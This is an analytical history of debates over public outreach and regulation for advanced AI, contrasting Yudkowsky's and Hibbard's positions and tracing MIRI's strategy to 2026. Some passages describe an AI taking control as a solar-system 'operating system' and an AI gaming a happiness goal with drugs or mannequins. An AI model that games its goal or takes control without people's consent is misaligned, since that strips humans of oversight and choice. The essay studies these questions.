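Yudkowsky's defence of staged disclosure is better than it may sound. Every introduction to a complicated subject leaves things out, and a physics teacher who starts with Newton isn't deceiving anybody. He kept the full account on the web and saw no point in toning it down, partly because he expected opponents to accuse the group of plotting the end of humanity whatever it published. He also described his methods in public, so suspicious readers could find out why an article put the attractive parts first.

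He went furthest in defending that order. He argued that people who already cared about the benefits would find it easier to accept that some risks were necessary. He admitted that this could look like leading readers "down the garden path", but he thought that whether it was manipulation or a sound use of emotion depended on whether the conclusion was correct. However, he said authors mustn't use a reader's attachment to the benefits to persuade them that there were no risks, because that would exploit what the reader wanted to believe.

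The trouble is that readers haven't yet decided whether the conclusion is correct. An equally sincere critic of AI could describe human extinction first, mention the medical benefits on a linked page, and defend that order in the same words. Each would be preparing readers to accept what the author already believed. Yudkowsky replied that readers could second-guess the author as they went from one document to the next, but this protects only readers who continue past the first document. By his own account many wouldn't, and he wanted articles to be harmless enough that readers could repeat the highlights to friends. Most people would therefore know only the mild version and would be the least able to recognize it as such.

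The honesty rule also depends on an author being able to change the scale of a story without changing its moral structure. Yudkowsky thought the benefits and risks stayed the same whether the story was about a few benevolent minds of modest power or machines rebuilding the solar system. But a reader might reasonably welcome a clever scientist and oppose a machine that is taking the planet apart, since people can ignore the scientist's bad advice but can't ignore the machine. The Plan also says its purpose was to bring about "the end of the human condition", which someone who had read only about healing the world could fairly call a different story.

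A plain warning that the full account is far more extreme might have frightened the people Yudkowsky was trying not to turn into opponents, which gave him a practical reason to leave it out. Lack of space doesn't explain the omission, because the warning would have taken only one sentence. He did want articles to include hints that there was more to the matter, and complained that some publishers disliked them, but readers wouldn't know from a hint that they might object to the rest.

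## Did preparation mean a democratic movement or keeping politics out?

Yudkowsky wanted to leave the public until last and hoped the singularity would never become a political issue. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to start with the public because he thought only voters could force the owners of intelligent machines to build them for everyone's benefit. He argued for this in May 2003 on SL4, Yudkowsky's mailing list.

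Hibbard had been interested in AI since the mid-1960s but made his career in another field. According to On Wisconsin, the university's alumni magazine, he joined its Space Science and Engineering Center in 1978 and worked on its largest projects for 26 years. In "Public Education and Control", the eleventh chapter of his book *Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2002) argued that intelligent machines would serve all humans, rather than themselves or a small group, only if the public understood the issues and took control of how the machines were designed.

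### Hibbard's case for a movement

In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) called intelligence the ultimate source of power. Humans rule other species because of it and gain power over one another through weapons, organisation and persuasion, which are all products of intelligence. He suggested thinking of a machine's power in terms of how many people it could know. A human can know about 200 others well, but a machine that knew everyone well and could talk to them all at once could predict and manipulate whole economies and political systems.

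He also thought that societies had become more equal partly because people are roughly equal in intelligence. By 2005 computers could match the chess skills that set Garry Kasparov apart from other people, but were nowhere near matching the skills Kasparov shared with everyone else. Machines far more intelligent than any human would end that rough equality, and their goals would largely determine how society treated its members.

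Hibbard expected the owners of the most powerful computers to choose those goals, not researchers. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) accepted that individuals would make the breakthroughs and that many of them would want to help humanity. But researchers publish their ideas, sell them or work for hire, and a government can seize those ideas, which he said had happened with cryptography in the 1970s. He thought the most dangerous AI would run on a five-billion-dollar computer rather than a researcher's five-thousand-dollar one. A corporation that owned such a computer would use the AI for profit, and a government would use it for political and military power.

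Hibbard thought democracies could prevent this, but only if voters paid attention. In his view, the public determines policy on the issues it cares about, and lobbyists usually determine the rest. He therefore considered it critical to educate the public and create a broad movement for regulation. The law would require machines to value the long-term happiness of all humans, with priority for the least happy, and an agency would monitor AI projects and enforce the rules. Public research money would help law-abiding projects stay ahead of illegal ones, and treaties would extend the system to other countries.

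Much of this argument holds even if AI develops in a way Hibbard didn't foresee, because it requires only that powerful AI be expensive and that its owners act as owners usually do. The argument is weaker in assuming that an engaged public will produce a good law, since voters can care intensely about an issue and still demand something useless or harmful.

Hibbard's models were the environmental and consumer safety movements and the campaigns to control nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He compared AI rules to those that stop companies from selling dangerous cars or polluting rivers. But people had usually seen the pollution or the car crashes before they demanded a law, while Hibbard needed them to act before the first superintelligent machine existed. Nuclear arms control is a closer match, because people have to prevent a full nuclear war before one ever happens, but even in that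 case Hiroshima had already shown them what a single bomb could do.

### Nine things to worry or dream about

Hibbard expected the politics of AI to be "complex and chaotic", with many issues competing for attention. He listed nine threats and opportunities, which fall under seven subjects.

| Subject | What people might hope for | What people might fear |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Wealth for everyone without work, and more time with family and friends | Total unemployment, and a population that becomes dependent and idle |
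| Ownership | | Machines that rule or own the world, more likely for a human elite than for themselves |
| War | Fighting without risking citizens' lives | Wars that are politically easy to start, and a loss of safety and freedom at home |
| Religion | | Friendships with conscious machines that undermine belief in a unique human soul |
| Entertainment | Perfect virtual reality | Addiction to it |
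| Science | Much greater knowledge | Discoveries with unpredictable effects |
| Human enhancement | Longer lives and greater intelligence | Enhanced people who are still selfish and hostile to outsiders |

Only the fear about ownership leads directly to the law Hibbard wanted. A driver who expects to lose his job may want a tax on robots, and a parent worried about virtual reality may want an age limit. Either could join a large and successful movement that never mentioned the goals of superintelligent machines. Such a movement would at least get politicians to discuss AI. They weren't doing so even where it plainly mattered to their plans.

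Hibbard's example was US Social Security, the public pension system, which plans 75 years ahead. Its trustees assumed that annual productivity growth, which had averaged 2.8 percent over the previous decade, would fall to 1.6 percent by 2013 and stay there until 2079. Over 75 years, a worker's hourly output would grow about eightfold at the higher rate and a little more than threefold at the lower. The trustees expected the pension fund to run out by 2041, and one proposed remedy was to raise the retirement age. The roboticist Hans Moravec had suggested gradually lowering it to birth, because he expected machines to take every job.

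Nobody in the Social Security debate had raised the possibility of intelligent machines. Hibbard supposed that politicians either didn't know about it or feared ridicule for bringing science fiction into a serious discussion. He thought unemployment would eventually force them to address it. He also thought automated weapons should force a public debate, because a small group with such weapons could rule without the cooperation of citizen soldiers. Drexler had feared this too.

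He knew the public might not have time to form a policy before the machines' owners controlled the world. But he thought a superintelligent machine would need experience of human society, and that gaining it would take a long time and be hard to hide.

### Keep it with the engineers

In "The Plan to Singularity", Yudkowsky described a nightmare scenario for his own future institute. Its programmers have a working AI that can improve itself, and they tell the board of directors that they're almost ready to run it. The directors are donors who had thought the singularity sounded cool, but now they lose their nerve. They meddle with the design and demand something like Asimov's laws, the rules Isaac Asimov invented in his science fiction to keep robots obedient and harmless.

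Yudkowsky thought whoever understood the AI best should decide how to program it, not the board, a vote among Singularitarians, or even a vote of everyone on Earth. He called the deepest policy questions about the singularity "ultimately, engineering questions", and he thought engineers' mistakes were less dangerous than making those questions political. If a democracy of Singularitarians could design the AI's goals, he asked, why not the government, and why shouldn't every television commentator second-guess the designers?

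This argument has some merit. Engineers decide how thick a bridge's cables should be, and putting that to a public vote would probably make the bridge less safe. But their expertise doesn't settle whether to build the bridge, where it should go or who pays for it, and people do vote on those questions. An AI's goals include both kinds of question. Engineers can judge whether a machine will reliably pursue a goal, but their expertise doesn't settle whether it should favour the least happy people, as Hibbard wanted.

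Yudkowsky also prepared for a government that disagreed with him. He thought the United States was unlikely to impose a complete, enforceable ban on AI research unless the singularity became a major public issue, and more likely to cut off government funding or require public disclosure. He could also imagine a few laws, which he deliberately didn't describe, that would force his project to move to Australia or even China. He advised keeping copies of everything abroad and remembering that programmers might one day have to contribute anonymously, using encryption. He saw a slight chance that legislators would give up the idea of a ban if they could see that it would only drive the work overseas. These precautions would have worked just as well against Hibbard's regulations, which is a good argument for the treaties Hibbard wanted.

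Yudkowsky (2001) made a fuller case against regulation in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length work on "Friendly AI", meaning AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them. He predicted that any rules Congress enforced would be "completely unworkable". Every proposal he had heard involved some feature that was supposed to be unbreakable or impossible to remove, as if the AI were a prisoner. He thought an AI that no longer had friendly goals would get around any such restraint, so the task was to give it goals it would choose to keep. He expected legislators to see many features he considered essential, such as the AI's ability to revise its own goals, as loopholes to close.

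Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could write a suitable law. The Foresight Institute's nanotechnology guidelines recommended that a self-copying device encrypt its blueprint, so that any copying error would scramble it. An inspector could check for that fairly easily, but couldn't check whether an AI's programmers had been honest with themselves about their reasons. He compared the problem to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code built from separate, well-defined parts. People who didn't understand the idea would write code that only looked modular.

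Yudkowsky argued that a review board of eminent scientists wouldn't help much either, because it could improve only the projects that understood the problem less well than the board did. If a board knew more than one of ten leading projects, it could help that one and get in the way of the other nine. He expected the brightest researchers to have the most advanced projects and to be the most likely to make their AI friendly. He preferred informal pressure from people free to judge each project for themselves, perhaps with the help of published tests and lists of design features.

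But by his own account a single unfriendly AI could end humanity, so improving the worst project might justify considerable trouble for the others. He would presumably reply that the worst project was unlikely to finish first. That assumes talent matters more than money, and elsewhere in the same work he admitted that it might not. He wrote that as computers became more powerful, building an AI would take less genius, but working out how to make it friendly would take as much as before. If differences in funding then mattered more than differences in talent, safety would depend on how widely AI researchers had accepted a workable theory of friendliness. Hibbard thought money already mattered more, because wealthy organisations could acquire the researchers' ideas.

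### Whether public awareness would help

Yudkowsky thought public awareness of AI could sometimes help. If people knew about AI and approved of it, he expected AI to advance faster than nanotechnology, which he considered an advantage because a friendly AI could help control nanotechnology's dangers. Public approval might also bring donations to nonprofit projects and help them catch up with commercial ones, which he saw as useful only if the nonprofits took more care over safety.

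He expected public disapproval to slow AI research but hardly slow the growth of computing power, so researchers would eventually find it easier to build an AI without having learned how to make it friendly. He thought people who disapproved would most likely do so out of panic, which would make bad laws more likely and encourage an "us vs. them" attitude to machines. That attitude would make his theory harder to explain. A protest group that described only the realistic dangers would do less harm, but he thought one was "spectacularly unlikely". He concluded that public misinformation had a good chance of peaking "at the worst possible time".

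Hibbard thought an uninformed public would leave the decisions to lobbyists, while Yudkowsky thought a half-informed public would take those decisions away from the engineers. Both could be right, since lobbyists may get their way while voters ignore a subject, and legislators may pass hasty laws once voters are frightened. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to educate people before they panic, which is what Hibbard proposed. Yudkowsky doubted that a campaign could teach them the right things, but he had little evidence either way because nobody had tried.

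### Name one regulation

Hibbard posted his critique on 9 May 2003 to SL4 and to another list for AI researchers. Yudkowsky replied within hours in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), and Hibbard answered the next day. By 26 May the discussion had split into so many threads that Hibbard gathered his replies into a single message. In it he quoted Ben Goertzel, who thought the most important division was between people who expected an AI to improve itself suddenly and those who expected gradual progress.

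Yudkowsky then asked Hibbard to name one specific regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would make a safe singularity more likely. He said no supporter of AI regulation had yet managed to do this. Hibbard answered that he supported regulation because of how likely unsafe AI was without it, not because he was confident he knew how to regulate it. At the institute's request, he also drafted a regulation.

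Hibbard proposed giving machines the goal of human happiness, as shown in faces, voices and body language, and having experts on human behaviour train them to recognise it. Yudkowsky objected, in a passage Hibbard quoted in his reply, that an AI could satisfy this goal with a euphoric drug or by making quintillions of microscopic mannequins. The design would seem to work while the AI was too weak to replace people with mannequins.

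Hibbard later called this absurd, because it assumed that humans could recognise other humans better than a superintelligent machine. But a machine might correctly distinguish mannequins from people and still make mannequins if its goal was to produce smiles. Hibbard's 2005 paper called for long-term life satisfaction instead of immediate pleasure, and for machines that kept relearning how to recognise people and their expressions. This is better, but it leaves open what would direct the machine towards the people themselves rather than the signs of their happiness.

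The exchange was Yudkowsky's best evidence against regulation. Hibbard was a competent scientist with good intentions, and his rule sounded humane. But if Yudkowsky's objection was sound and Congress had passed the rule, every law-abiding project would have had to build the same fatal mistake into its machine. A law that prescribes an AI's goals is therefore dangerous until somebody knows which goals are safe. Legislators don't need to know the right design, however, to require developers to disclose what they are doing, submit to outside tests or pay for the damage they cause, as recent AI bills in the US Congress would in various ways. Yudkowsky was also comparing regulation with careful work by the best researchers, while Hibbard was comparing it with what corporations and armies would choose if nobody stopped them.

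Hibbard wrote afterwards that the institute's "contempt for the democratic process" stood out in the debate, and he attributed it to contempt for the general public. It reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. The charge of contempt for the public was somewhat unfair to Yudkowsky, who didn't trust his own directors, eminent scientists or fellow Singularitarians with the decision either. But ordinary people would have had just as little say whether he despised them or distrusted everyone.

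In a May email titled *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the institute meant to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked who other than a government would enforce its design. In 2001, Yudkowsky had imagined something close to a takeover. He thought a friendly superhuman AI would probably become a kind of operating system for the solar system. It would stop people from harming one another and let each person choose between staying on Earth and becoming an uploaded mind with a six-billionth share of the solar system.

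Yudkowsky said the programmers wouldn't make that decision, because the AI would work out for itself whether such an arrangement was good for people. He listed objections it would have to consider, including the claim that no single entity can be trusted with power. But the objectors would have had no vote beforehand and perhaps no way to reverse the result. Hibbard thought people should settle such questions through politics, so for him an AI's consideration of their objections could not replace their consent.

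Despite the quarrel, Hibbard became a research associate of Yudkowsky's institute in December 2012, according to *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, his dated list of his writings and activities. He also lists winning the institute's prize for a paper on AI safety that month. He continued to call the political dangers of AI more serious than the technical ones.

### Majoritarian and local strategies

In a chapter he drafted in 2006 for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2007) described the disagreement more clearly by sorting plans for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate. A "local" strategy needs enough talent, money and determination in one place to complete a particular task. A "majoritarian" strategy needs most members of a large group to cooperate, such as most voters in a country or most AI researchers. A "unanimous" strategy fails if anyone refuses.

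Suppose twenty projects each build a powerful AI, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of making it safe. If one unsafe AI is enough to destroy humanity, all twenty must succeed, and the chance of that is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 percent. If a majority of safe AIs can contain the unsafe ones, humanity is almost certain to survive. If the first AI can prevent any later one from doing harm, only the first project matters, and the chance of survival is 95 percent.

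The right strategy depends on what AI can do, and people can't change that by voting. Yudkowsky thought a majoritarian strategy would work only if the first AI couldn't cause a global catastrophe by itself and a majority of friendly AIs could protect people from the rest. That would resemble the world before nuclear and biological weapons, when criminals could do damage but couldn't destroy civilisation. He thought an AI was more likely to make a sharp jump in intelligence and leave everyone else behind, as humans had left chimpanzees behind, in which case somebody had to get the first AI right.

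He also thought that building a movement was unlikely to work in practice, because it takes decades, enormous effort, luck and a public already somewhat willing to listen. People overestimate the odds, he thought, because history books describe the few movements that had an impact and leave out the many that never amounted to anything. He advised people not to try a majoritarian strategy unless they were willing to devote their whole lives to it, and added that one life wouldn't be enough. He thought raising a hundred million dollars was hard, but vastly easier than changing politics worldwide.

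Yudkowsky did leave room for regulation. If AI developed gradually, he wrote, laws could require researchers to report publicly how they planned to make their AIs friendly, or could penalise researchers whose AIs caused damage. Such laws wouldn't prevent every mistake, but they might be enough to make most AIs friendly. This is a fair answer to the challenge he had set Hibbard three years earlier. In the Plan, he had treated disclosure rules, like the first of these laws, as something hostile politicians might impose.

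He argued that it was safer to prepare for a sudden jump. If no jump came, people could switch to making most AIs friendly, and the technical work would still be useful. A plan that assumed slow progress would fail completely if progress was fast. This makes sense for the technical work, since a design that keeps the first AI safe would help with later ones too. But a political movement that takes decades to build won't be ready in time if people wait to start until they need it. Someone who took seriously both his warning about sudden jumps and his estimate of how long movements take would want some people working on each strategy from the start.

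### Bans, access and the freedom to innovate

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, went further than Hibbard. In April 2000 he argued in *Wired* that humanity should give up the most dangerous research in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He cited the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as precedents, and wanted scientists and engineers to adopt an ethical code like the Hippocratic oath.

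Hibbard and Yudkowsky both rejected this. Yudkowsky objected to Joy's use of the word "we", arguing that humanity had never been united enough to give up a useful technology. He thought that if most countries banned AI, computers would still improve, and AI would come within reach of a government that ignored the ban, then of a small group, and finally of one person in a basement. He wanted to see a worldwide ban on nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses, before he would believe in one on AI.

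He also worried about how people compare risks. They might prefer a plan with a 5 percent chance of avoiding all danger, but a 90 percent risk of extinction if it failed, to a plan with a fixed 20 percent risk. The first plan sounds better because it could avoid all danger, but its overall risk of extinction is 85.5 percent. The numbers were only an illustration, and Joy could have replied that a ban would look far better if it had a 90 percent chance of working.

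Hibbard agreed that the benefits of AI would be hard to resist and that secret projects would become easier to run. He thought governments should regulate AI rather than ban it, partly because regulated superintelligent machines would be good at detecting illegal technology. But until such machines exist, a laboratory that could evade a ban could also evade regulation. His better answer was public funding, since researchers who can work legally and with government money have less reason to hide.

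James Hughes, a sociologist who helped run the World Transhumanist Association, was Hibbard's most natural ally among the transhumanists. In essays and a 2004 book he argued for a "democratic transhumanism", in which governments would make new technologies safe and give everyone access to them. Hibbard recommended one of the essays, *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, in 2007. Hughes focused mostly on changes to the human body and mind, such as longer lives and genetic enhancement. His movement could therefore offer voters something they might want for themselves, while Hibbard mainly offered protection from machines that didn't yet exist.

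The Extropy Institute entered politics to defend technology from its opponents. In February 2004 it held an online meeting, the Vital Progress Summit, in response to the President's Council on Bioethics, which had raised concerns in a 2003 report about using biotechnology to enhance people. Max More's Proactionary Principle came out of the discussions. It was an alternative to the precautionary principle, which lets regulators restrict a technology before anyone has proved it harmful. More wanted decision-makers to protect the freedom to innovate, to rely on science rather than collective emotion, and to weigh the losses from a restriction as carefully as the dangers it might prevent.

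This works well for a new drug, where delay also harms patients and doctors can learn from trials. It is much harder to apply to a superintelligent machine, because there is no record of earlier failures to estimate the danger from, and the first serious failure might leave no chance to try again. Hibbard thought libertarians already accepted, or should accept, government regulation of artillery and nuclear weapons. He thought a movement had to persuade them that superintelligent machines were at least as dangerous.

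### What each of them asked of the public

| Position | What the public had to know | What it had to do | What it would control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard | That intelligent machines bring power, and that their owners will choose their goals | Build a broad movement and demand regulation | The goals of the most powerful machines, through elected governments |
| Yudkowsky, 2000–2001 | Very little, and preferably nothing that would frighten it | Leave the engineers alone, while a few people gave money or skills | Nothing directly, though a friendly AI would respect each person's wishes |
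| Joy | That some technologies are too dangerous to develop | Support a ban, with scientists refusing to do the work | Which technologies anyone may develop |
| Hughes | That new technologies could be safe and open to all | Vote and campaign for safety rules and equal access | Safety and distribution, through government, with individuals choosing what to use |
| Extropy Institute, 2004 | What restrictions cost, as well as what technologies risk | Resist restrictions based on fear | Its own use of technology, with limits only where the evidence justified them |

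Hibbard asked the most of the public, because people would have to make AI a high priority and then act together for years. If most of them had only heard of AI and worried about it, he would have expected lobbyists to keep writing the rules. In 2000, Yudkowsky considered a public that had barely heard of the singularity close to ideal, so he could have seen success in the same opinion poll that Hibbard saw as failure.

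## Why did the Singularity Institute turn away from the public and later return?

The Singularity Institute changed its mind about public outreach mostly when its view of the alternatives changed. Yudkowsky had planned to leave the general public until last, but by 2006 the institute was holding public conferences. It gave them up at the end of 2012 to concentrate on mathematics, and made the public a priority again about ten years later.

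It also changed its message. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, describes the Institute's original mission as building safe advanced AI. But Malo Bourgon, the organisation's chief executive, writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that in 2000 the Institute wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because it assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky later decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the Institute turned to making smarter-than-human AI safe. If he had won over a mass audience in 2000, he would have urged it to speed up work that he now wants governments to stop.

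### The Singularity Summits

Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit at Stanford University in 2006, and the Institute held one every year until 2012, in New York or the San Francisco Bay Area. Drexler, More and Bostrom spoke at the first, but so did the environmental writer Bill McKibben, a critic of human enhancement. The *San Francisco Chronicle* called the first summit a coming-out party for transhumanism, and the Associated Press covered the second.

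Bourgon writes that the Institute's main aim in these years was to build communities concerned with clear thinking and with existential risks, meaning dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. The Summits only partly suited that aim, because someone could attend one without thinking about whether AI might kill everyone. According to MIRI's history, the Summits covered robotics, brain-computer interfaces and regenerative medicine as well as AI. The 2011 speakers included David Ferrucci, who had led the team behind IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson, and Ken Jennings, one of the champions Watson had beaten that year.

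A few of the people the Summits reached had much more influence on AI than the rest of the audience. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the 2010 Summit, the year they co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Thiel became one of its first investors. Hassabis and Legg took the dangers of AI seriously, but their company also did a great deal to bring powerful AI closer. Reaching able people was therefore also risky, because someone convinced that superhuman AI is possible may decide to build it.

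### Calming voices

While the Institute was trying to interest people in the dangers of AI, the main professional society for AI researchers, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), wanted to reassure them. In August 2009 an AAAI panel suggested telling people and organisations about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". Hibbard (2010) quoted this advice and objected to it in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*.

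Hibbard agreed with the panel that machines would serve humans, "but not necessarily all humans". As before, he feared what the machines' owners would do with them; he didn't argue that the machines would escape human control. Kurzweil had tried to reassure people by saying that AI would be part of our bodies and brains and so would share our values. Hibbard found little comfort in this, given how much misery humans had caused one another.

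He also extended his earlier worry about unequal minds. The best minds might speak languages that ordinary people couldn't learn. The law already gives children and animals fewer rights than adults, and he thought it might come to rank adults by intelligence too. If people needed a larger brain to earn the money to buy one, poor families could never catch up.

Hibbard wanted a public debate that relied neither on film plots nor on experts' assurances, but he was more confident than his evidence justified. He expected machines far more intelligent than humans within the lifetimes of children already born, mainly because the brain is a physical object and technology can eventually do whatever is physically possible. That is a good reason to think such machines can exist, but not a reason to expect them by any particular date. The panel's plan had the same weakness, since researchers could inform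 the public that radical outcomes were unlikely only if they had good grounds for thinking so. Experts can be confident and wrong, as Fermi was when he was 90 percent sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction.

### The wrong messenger

In August 2010, the same month as Hibbard's essay, members of LessWrong argued over whether the Institute was putting people off. The argument started with *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a post by a mathematics graduate student who signed himself Jonah S. when he mentioned it on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

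Jonah argued that when someone who campaigns on a subject makes a claim people find unbelievable, they think less of the subject as well as the speaker, even if the claim is true. They may also avoid the subject so that nobody associates them with the speaker. His main example was an interview in which Yudkowsky considered what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Yudkowsky named a colleague who would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", but said he currently knew of nobody who could replace him on the project itself. Jonah wrote that listeners had no way to check such a claim, and that people are quick to suspect anyone who seems to be claiming too much status.

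He concluded that donations to the Institute were probably making existential risks worse, and advised donors to withhold money until the Institute required its staff to be more careful. Carl Shulman, who worked with the Institute, thought it did some harm of this kind but more good. Michael Vassar, its president, had discussed the matter with Jonah privately. As Jonah understood him, Vassar thought that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be worth reaching.

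Some readers thought Jonah had understated the problem. One newcomer, who was sympathetic to the cause, wrote that a recent quarrel, after which a popular member called Roko left the site, would make any stranger suspect a "loony cult". Other readers then checked LessWrong against published lists of criteria for cults. One concluded that it probably qualified, while another, using the same lists, concluded that it probably didn't and that only one of the first list's six criteria strongly applied.

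Jonah had little evidence that Yudkowsky had made people less interested in existential risks. Most of the clever people he had met who knew of Yudkowsky didn't believe him, but most clever people who had never heard of Yudkowsky weren't working on existential risks either. To show that Yudkowsky had changed their minds, Jonah needed to know what they thought beforehand. He later softened his criticism. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* (October 2010), he admitted that his posts had in a sense failed, partly because he had presented them without enough care. In 2014 he added a note to the original post saying that he had based it on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the Institute, and that the criticisms no longer applied.

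### A few able people

The Institute was meanwhile becoming more interested in research. In a conversation with GiveWell (2011), it said it was still laying the groundwork for a project to build a friendly AI, which could eventually cost several million dollars a year. GiveWell's interviewer agreed that unfriendly AI threatened humanity's survival, but still wanted to know whether to tell existing donors to keep giving or to stop. The Institute's strategic plan, published that August, included outreach alongside research and improvements to the organisation.

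In December 2012 the Institute sold its name, its web domain and the Summit to Singularity University, a company Kurzweil had co-founded. The next month it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For the next several years it worked mostly on mathematical problems that it thought researchers would have to solve before anyone could build a safe superhuman AI. It recruited through small workshops instead of large conferences.

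In *MIRI strategy*, a 2013 LessWrong discussion, a reader asked why MIRI didn't make a pamphlet or video to convince large numbers of people that AI was dangerous. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, replied that Yudkowsky had spent the early years appealing to people directly, which had mostly attracted people interested in future technology. When Yudkowsky gave them basic arguments, such as the argument that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, their responses were "basically random". So he wrote a long series of essays on reasoning and a popular Harry Potter fan novel about a boy who thinks like a scientist. These attracted people who wanted to think better, who Muehlhauser said were much more likely to do something useful once they heard about AI.

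He thought a charity that digs wells in Africa might gain roughly five supporters from 1,000 pamphlets, while MIRI would need roughly 100,000 to gain as many. That is one useful person per 20,000 pamphlets, whereas Yudkowsky had estimated one helper per 1,000 readers in 2000. MIRI had once tried a four-page pamphlet, and "it accomplished nothing".

That trial was weaker evidence than it sounds. If MIRI had given the pamphlet to 1,000 people and it had worked as well as a pamphlet about wells, the chance of finding no supporters would have been less than 1 percent. At Muehlhauser's rate for AI, it would have been about 95 percent. So a small trial could show that AI was harder to explain than wells, but not whether a better pamphlet would have done five times as well as the first.

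The reader who had suggested a pamphlet claimed that he had needed less than an hour to persuade intelligent people to take the danger seriously. When someone asked what "seriously" meant, he said they had begun to accept the arguments and to worry, and had agreed to read more. Muehlhauser was counting only people who had gone on to act, so they could both be right about how easy persuasion was.

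Another commenter preferred to focus on eminent scientists, whose support would let junior researchers study AI safety openly without ruining their careers. Some were studying it as a hobby while doing a doctorate in something else. But an AI researcher in the same discussion complained that MIRI hadn't convinced him or many of his colleagues. He wanted a technical case for the danger before anyone made a video for the public.

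MIRI never gave up outreach completely. Muehlhauser had a standard 25-minute talk, which he gave at Facebook and two smaller technology companies, and he promoted popular books on AI risk. But he saw the public mainly as a source of researchers and donors. He did not expect large numbers of ordinary people to affect the outcome, and neither of the strategies he compared was designed to build support among voters.

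### Back to the public

MIRI's mathematical research did not go as it had hoped. In 2017 it started a second line of research that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who led MIRI by then, wrote that the new work had "largely failed". In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, MIRI revised two judgements, according to Bourgon. In 2023 it became more pessimistic about finding a technical solution in time, partly because OpenAI's new models were better than some MIRI staff had expected. In a poll that autumn, most MIRI researchers expected artificial general intelligence within ten years. MIRI also became more hopeful about the public. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the largest AI systems was the magazine's most visited page for a week.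 Non-specialist readers and politicians reacted more sensibly than MIRI had expected. At a private Senate forum, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer asked Bourgon and the other guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described broad public communication and policy change as the new top priority. The aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon thought such efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to. One colleague argued in a footnote to the update that MIRI was better at research and should instead aim technical arguments at regulators and AI companies.

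In May 2024 MIRI published a communications strategy by Gretta Duleba, its communications manager. Duleba named policymakers as the main audience but wrote that MIRI must also reach the public, because elected politicians want to please voters. Hibbard had said much the same twenty years earlier. Technical readers remained an audience, partly because MIRI wanted critics who could test its arguments.

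Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic, but she refused. She wrote that many other organisations were already giving the public a watered-down message, though many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. She also argued that audiences could tell when someone was managing them, and that only the full message could justify a request as enormous as MIRI's. She did agree that MIRI should look for a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, which would have helped in 2010.

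MIRI also reversed Yudkowsky's old plan to present the benefits first. It now starts with human extinction and puts the hopes in footnotes, where Duleba writes that never building smarter-than-human machines would be tragic. Bourgon adds that Yudkowsky and Soares want people to enhance human intelligence first, perhaps by copying minds into computers, and leave the problem of safe AI to those smarter humans. MIRI doesn't hide this, but a voter who supports a halt because AI feels unnatural might be surprised to learn what some of the campaigners want to do with the extra time.

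### The book and after

MIRI's communications work went slowly at first. Howe writes in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that two people handled communications at the start of 2024. Journalists had wanted more interviews than MIRI could supply in 2023, but demand had fallen by 2024. Veterans knew how clever people tended to misread their arguments, while the new writers were used to explaining things to ordinary audiences. Each group doubted the other's approach, and Duleba concluded that this disagreement was a major obstacle to finishing anything. MIRI missed its deadline for a new website and began testing messages on outsiders.

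It also had little money for a campaign on this scale. *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* projected spending of $5.6 million for the year, about the same as in its quieter years and far below the $100 million minimum in Yudkowsky's old plan.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published by Yudkowsky and Soares in September 2025, argues that any superhuman AI built with current methods will kill everyone. Soares explained their political remedy in an interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame, *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026). Companies need tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to train a leading AI, so he wants the United States and China to monitor these chips as governments monitor the material for nuclear weapons. He thought an agreement between the two countries would be enough to stop everyone else.

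Soares also told the magazine that readers should take the title as a common-sense warning, not a certainty. If a bus is heading for a cliff, a tree might catch it on the way down, but the passengers should stop the bus before they work out the odds. This claim is more modest than the title and reaches fewer people.

The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, and Exame called it one of the publishing phenomena of 2025. By June 2026 it was available in seven other languages. MIRI (2025) announced that *The New Yorker* had included it in a list of the year's best books so far. Other reviewers were unconvinced, including *New Scientist*'s, who told readers that AI wasn't going to kill them all. The sales show that many people were curious enough to buy the book, but not whether they believed it or acted on it. On a forum for effective altruists, people who try to do the most good with their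 money, a commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* still asked why a rational donor should choose MIRI over other organisations, nearly the same question GiveWell had asked in 2011.

MIRI kept expanding its outreach. *MIRI Newsletter 125* reported in 2026 that the communications team had grown from five people to thirteen. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), a June newsletter, introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs, privacy and low-quality AI content. MIRI hopes that readers who come for those subjects will become more willing to consider the long-term risks. This plan is closer to Yudkowsky's staged approach from 2000 than to Duleba's strategy of leading with the full message.

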